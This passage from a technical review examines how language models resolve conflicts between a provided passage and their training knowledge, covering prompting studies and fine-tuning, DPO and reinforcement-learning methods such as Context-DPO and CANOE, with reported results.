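Verify, a prompt that asked models to check the passage, made them accept more false answers. With this prompt, o4-mini switched from another reply to the false answer on 976 questions and switched the other way on only six. Verify also reduced accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini lost those correct answers mostly by declining to answer.

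To see which instruction was responsible, Lai and Huang compared more prompts on 902 questions about events after the cutoffs. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%, compared with 95.6% under Verify. All five models in this comparison adopted more false answers when the passage had priority, and fewer with Verify than with priority alone. Giving the passage priority therefore seems to increase the adoption of false answers, and asking for a check seems to reverse part of that increase. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison does not fully isolate either instruction.

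Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two disagreed. Across the five models, this prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had replaced with false ones. Accuracy with true passages stayed within 1 point of the Baseline result.

The warning works only if the model already knows the answer. For events after the models' training cutoffs, models could answer at most 10% of the questions without a passage. Even with the warning, o4-mini adopted 75.2% of the false answers about these events. The exact rates depend on Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the passages and graded the answers. A second model agreed with 92% of the grades in a sample of 200, but no person checked the grades.

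### Why a story needs a different rule

Lai and Huang count "Julian Castro" as an error because the question is about the real world. If the same passage came from a novel and the question asked whom Biden chose in the novel, "Julian Castro" would be correct and the real nominee's name would be an override. The passage's wording and the model's memory could be the same in both cases, but only in the first could something outside the passage show that it is wrong.

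A news passage can be wrong about the events it reports, so a reader with other evidence has good reason to doubt a surprising claim, especially if the passage names no source. But the author of a story decides what happens in it, and the stated conditions of a puzzle define the problem. If a puzzle makes the rabbits permanently infertile, knowledge about ordinary rabbits is no reason to doubt it. The prompt that told models to trust their own knowledge would be bad advice here, because it tells them to treat a surprising statement as a probable mistake.

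The opposite instruction, to use only the text, goes too far for most stories. A reader needs general knowledge to understand that someone who died in a plane crash cannot go shopping the next day. A better rule is that stated facts take priority over what usually happens, and general knowledge fills in what the text leaves open. If a character moves the milk to a bookcase, the reader should accept that the milk is there and can still infer that it will probably go sour.

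Decoding and steering methods cannot apply this distinction by themselves. FIDES gives a passage more weight the more sharply it conflicts with what the model learned in training. This helps with an unusual story, but it also gives the most weight to a news report that contradicts a fact the model learned well. The steering vector from Lou and colleagues can shift the model towards either the passage or its training, but someone has to choose the direction for each text.

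The right response to the same sentence can depend on the setting. In the altered medical ethics case, the parents' consent to the transfusion is a condition of the exercise, so the model should accept it. In a hospital record, the same statement could be a clerical error with serious consequences. There, the model should point out what the record says and ask someone to confirm it rather than proceed as if the parents had refused.

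## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change reliance on the text

Prompting, decoding and steering don't change a model's weights, so someone has to apply them each time. Further training could instead make a model rely more on stated facts by default. Every chatbot has already been through instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a base model on requests paired with good responses. Many of these requests include a passage, so instruction tuning should teach a model to use what it reads. It does at first, but the effect can reverse as training continues.

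### When memory already supplies the answer

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public datasets and tested them during training on prompts that contradicted their memory. In one run, Llama's accuracy on passages about fictional world events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. On the proverbs from MemoTrap, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept improving long after the decline began, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline.

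The explanation starts from two kinds of training example. In the first, which Goyal and colleagues call context-critical, the model needs the passage to answer the question. An example is a passage stating that Emmy loved playing the violin, followed by a question about which instrument Emmy played. In the second kind, the model can answer from memory, as it could if the passage were about Einstein.

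Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts by giving "violin" a probability of 5% for Emmy and 60% for Einstein. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 3.0 for Emmy and 0.5 for Einstein. Emmy accounts for 85% of the total, so training at first mainly teaches the model to read. Once the probabilities have reached 95% and 80%, the losses are 0.05 and 0.22, and Einstein accounts for about 81% of the total. The model can reduce the remaining loss by relying more on what it knows about Einstein. Huang and colleagues gave a similar account of overshadowing, but in their case the late shift in the loss helped the model learn rare statements, while here it favors prior knowledge over the passage.

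Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a simplified transformer with one layer, where the first training step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back towards the subject. The proof doesn't show that the same thing happens in a full-sized network, but their experiments point that way:

- Removing the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model had not simply memorised more of the tested facts.
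- Keeping only the examples that came with a context did not prevent it either. Nor did training on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain every answer word for word.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context almost stopped the decline. Scores on the ordinary tests were lower than after training on the full dataset.

The last result is the most informative, because it shows that training on passages that contain the answer teaches a model to read them only if it can't answer without them.

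### A marker for questions that depend on the text

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a related decline in a task with no deliberate conflict. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models for the information in that sentence. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models missed it more often than their base versions did.

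Much of the loss came from the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-chat recovered 92.1% of the sentence's key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The model could evidently still find the sentence, but it gave the user's words less attention when the template marked them as the user's. Artificially increasing that attention raised the figure from 92.1% to 93.8%, but slightly lowered accuracy on questions that required arithmetic.

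To remedy this, the researchers added a special marker to the training requests that depended on their context. They identified these requests by scoring how much attention the words in each response gave to the user's text, using the attention head that gave the most. With a cut-off of 0.6, only 10% to 23% of the requests in three common datasets qualified. The marker lets a model learn to respond differently to these requests than to the rest.

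When every test question carried the marker, accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on the hidden-sentence task, where one version of Llama-2-7B rose from 33.8% to 70.1%. But its rating for general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, and the ratings of two other combinations also fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may also associate the marker with the style of the small group of examples that had it.

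A user could leave the marker off general requests but would have to know when to use it, as with the hint about an unusual condition. SQuAD passages also seldom contradict what a model knows, so these gains are evidence of better reading but don't show that the model overrides stated facts less often.

### Training on passages that contradict memory

When the facts in a passage are changed, a model that answers from memory will be wrong. Goyal and colleagues added question-and-answer examples with swapped names to Alpaca, one of their instruction datasets, equal to 10% of its size. The model then followed altered biographies much more often, but its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, and it did no better on MemoTrap's proverbs. Adding only 1% to another dataset had little effect, good or bad.

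The drop on SQuAD suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid the answer it remembered, rather than just to follow the passage. Both behaviors give the same result on the swapped examples, but when the passage is true, avoiding the remembered answer can mean rejecting the correct one.

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used swapped facts differently, showing the model a right and a wrong response to the same question. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a passage around each one and then replaced the key names. In one example, the footballer Bobby Moore becomes American and Željko Komšić becomes president of the United States. The question is who leads Moore's country of citizenship. The faithful response uses the altered facts to reach Komšić, while the stubborn one uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

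Their objective, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the log-odds of the faithful response over the stubborn one before and after training. If d is the increase, then

loss = −log σ(β × d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and β sets how closely the model must stay to its original version. The loss starts at 0.69, when d is zero, and falls as d grows. If the faithful response goes from ten times less likely than the stubborn one to ten times more likely, d is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. The method therefore trains directly on the balance that decides an override.

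The table gives the share of single-fact questions on which each model gave the passage's answer.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on faithful responses only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The share of remembered answers fell from 26–44% to 3–13%. Bi and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning on faithful responses is not enough. That conclusion may be too strong, since Goyal and colleagues got a clear gain on altered biographies from ordinary fine-tuning with swapped names. A baseline that hardly moves may have had too little training.

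Bi and colleagues checked the effect on knowledge with TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Accuracy on the strictest measure changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points, so the models had lost little of the knowledge that TruthfulQA covers. The test does not measure whether they had become easier to mislead with a false news report, which is the more likely harm.

### Reinforcement learning for faithfulness

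Reinforcement learning, as in the study of rewritten story endings, scores a model's own answers and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each answer's score, or reward, with those of a group of answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are wrong, they all have the average reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

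Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO to this problem in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, calling their method CANOE. It uses four kinds of artificial questions with short answers that a program can check, and three rule-based rewards. The training also covers long answers, so that the model doesn't become good only at short ones. The researchers report large gains on 11 other tasks.

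*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) later compared both methods by training them on part of the data from Bi and colleagues and testing them on the rest. The paper itself proposes a competing method. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected wording. The second test, FaithEval, uses different passages and was not part of the training.

| Model and test | Untrained | Context-DPO | CANOE |
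|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, swapped facts | 49.0% | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped facts | 64.2% | 63.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, swapped facts | 44.0% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FaithEval | 53.1% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, FaithEval | 23.8% | 24.0% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B, FaithEval | 37.7% | 31.8% | 44.9% |

Reinforcement learning looks clearly better here, but exact-match scores can also rise because a model has learned to answer briefly. On a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, CANOE's gain on FaithEval shrinks from 36 points to 15 for Qwen3-8B. Mistral-7B's gain of 7 points becomes a loss of almost 5. Context-DPO barely changed Qwen3-8B's results on any test, so the training may not have worked. The main results include the trained models only on questions with passages, so they don't show how either method affected the models' ordinary knowledge.

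The competing method uses a small classifier to detect, from the network's activity, sentences that contradict facts the model has learned. Fine-tuning then rewards attention to the words the classifier marks. This method beat both others on both tests. As the researchers gave the attention reward more weight, attention to the marked words kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. This agrees with the finding from Basu and colleagues that a model can attend to an answer without using it. The classifier might also miss the deciding sentence in a riddle, because that sentence contradicts no fact the model has learned.

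Other recent work changes the reward. *GRACE* (2026) adds a reward for the share of reasoning steps that agree with the context, to counter the kind of gradual drift that Jang and colleagues observed. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two different contexts. If the contexts call for different answers, a model that answers from memory cannot earn both rewards.

Reinforcement learning can also reinforce the wrong habit if the answer key is wrong. *ConvMem* (2026) describes a document that called a filmmaker Lev Yilmaz, while the dataset's answer key had "Levni Yilmaz". An agent trained by reinforcement learning gave the key's version. This is a single case, reported by the developers of a rival system, but it shows how such training could reward memory over the text.

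### Old circuits with new weights

Training could change a model's answers by building new components to settle conflicts, or by changing how strongly existing ones act. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, September 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, using false statements from ParaConflict, most of them about which sport an athlete plays. The table shows how often each version followed the false statement.

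| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Supporting passage, base | Supporting passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to reject a false sentence given without support, but hardly changed their response to a passage that supported it. Pandere and colleagues regard the first change as sensible scepticism towards an unsupported claim. The tuned models could also be copying the prompt less. The prompt stated the false fact and then repeated the same sentence up to its last word, which could lead a base model to copy the ending. The tuned models also received the prompts without their chat template, so the percentages may not reflect how they behave in normal use. Fouilhé and colleagues, who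 likewise used raw text, found that further training made some model families rely more on memory and others more on the passage.

The researchers then ranked attention heads by how much a small change in each one's output would shift the balance between the two answers. With single false sentences, the base and tuned versions shared eight or nine of their ten most important heads, depending on the model. Two lists of ten heads chosen at random would share almost none. The connections between components overlapped less, particularly in Qwen.

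Disabling the five leading context heads made the base models follow the false sentence 31 to 83 percentage points less often, and the tuned models 10 to 34 points less often. Disabling five random heads from the same part of the network made almost no difference, which confirmed that the leading heads affected the answer. The effect was smaller after tuning partly because the tuned models seldom followed the false sentence in the first place.

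So in these models, instruction tuning mostly changed how strongly existing heads acted. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training that improves the use of context. Pandere and colleagues expect steering methods developed on a base model to work on its tuned version too. That is plausible, but finding that the same heads matter doesn't establish that a steering method will transfer, and all three models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

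### Reinforcement learning against a known prior

In most of these experiments, nobody knows how strong the model's prior was or how far the evidence should have moved it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem in November 2026 by writing all the training data themselves. Their models learned from 9 million short games in which, for example, a key opens a locked chest four times in five. In a small share of games, ν, the lock has changed. The key then never works, but another tool does, such as a hammer. After the key has failed k times, the probability that the lock has changed is

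π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

For ν = 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes 44%, so an ideal player switches after two failures.

A scripted player in the training games switched with exactly these probabilities, and the models learned to do almost the same. After one failure they gave the hammer a probability of 22%, and after two failures, 56%. GRPO, with a reward for leaving the room in time, changed these figures to 10% and 77%. For a lock that changed in 30% of games, the probability after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. Reinforcement learning therefore moved the models towards whichever action was the better choice, rather than simply strengthening the familiar one.

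Training failed when the right action was too rare to begin with. The researchers made some of the scripted players switch too late, so the training games seldom showed a timely switch. When a timely switch appeared in 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the small probability that the models had given it by a quarter to a half.

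The best predictor of whether a run learned was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. If a model solves an altered riddle in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains a correct answer about 15% of the time, and it would take about 235 groups to get 35 successful ones. At 0.01%, it would take about 22,000. The threshold of 35 is specific to this small world, but reinforcement learning has the same difficulty wherever correct answers are rare. Context-DPO avoids it because its training data supplies the correct response.

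### A frequent rule that was easier to abandon

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also varied how many games contained a given rule, from 900 to 90,000. The models responded less to each failure when they had seldom seen the rule. If familiarity alone made a rule hard to override, the models would have responded least for the rules they had seen most, as earlier work on how training data shapes learning from context had suggested.

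Whether this result counts against the idea that frequent patterns override rare facts depends on what "frequent" means. With ν = 5%, a rule that appeared in 90,000 games came with about 4,500 examples of a changed lock, and one that appeared in 900 games came with about 45. Exposure therefore left the ratio of usual to unusual cases at 19 to 1, and the overshadowing law from Zhang and colleagues is about that ratio. When the researchers changed the ratio, the expected effect appeared. After one failure, the models gave the hammer a 22% probability for the more reliable rule and 67% for the less reliable one.

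The result is evidence against the idea that models stick to a familiar pattern because it was repeated many times, but not against the idea that they do so because usual cases far outnumber unusual ones. Both conditions probably hold for a famous riddle. If the ratio matters more, the surgeon riddle is hard to override mainly because almost every copy of it ends the same way, and less because it is well known.

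A brief test on OLMo-3-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, gave a more familiar result. After one failure, the final version switched 95% of the time for rules it weakly preferred and 74% of the time for rules it strongly preferred. Part of this difference existed before any failure. The test covered nine rules and measured the strength of the model's preferences, not how often the rules appeared in its training text, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of a lack of exceptions. A failed key is also ambiguous evidence, unlike a stated fact.

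### From swapped names to altered stories

Training on swapped names would be more useful if it also helped with altered puzzles and stories. The closest test of this is MemoTrap's proverbs, where training on Goyal and colleagues' swapped data brought no improvement. Other methods transferred better, but to tasks more like their training data. Context-DPO raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 58.4% to 82.3% when the changed facts came as a list of edits with five worked examples, but these were still isolated facts about named subjects. Yoon and colleagues' negation training worked on datasets it had not used, but the questions had the same form.

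Two of the earlier studies trained models on altered stories and tested them on new ones. Training on gender-swapped fairy tales barely raised scores on other swapped tales. Fine-tuning on human rewrites of changed stories made two of three models contradict themselves more. In both cases, a model could do well on most of the training examples without working out what the change implied.

The account from Goyal and colleagues suggests that a training set for riddles would work better if it paired each famous riddle with an altered version. A model can answer the famous version without reading closely, as with the Einstein example. No single answer fits both versions, so the model has to use the changed words to tell them apart. Including the originals should also discourage the model from always reading literally, much as true passages might have protected accuracy on SQuAD.

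A fair test would use riddles absent from this training, each in its original, altered and reworded form. Reinforcement learning might be enough for some current models, because even the weakest model in *The Riddle Riddle* answered about 30% of the altered riddles correctly. If a model never gets a riddle right, the training data would have to supply the answer.
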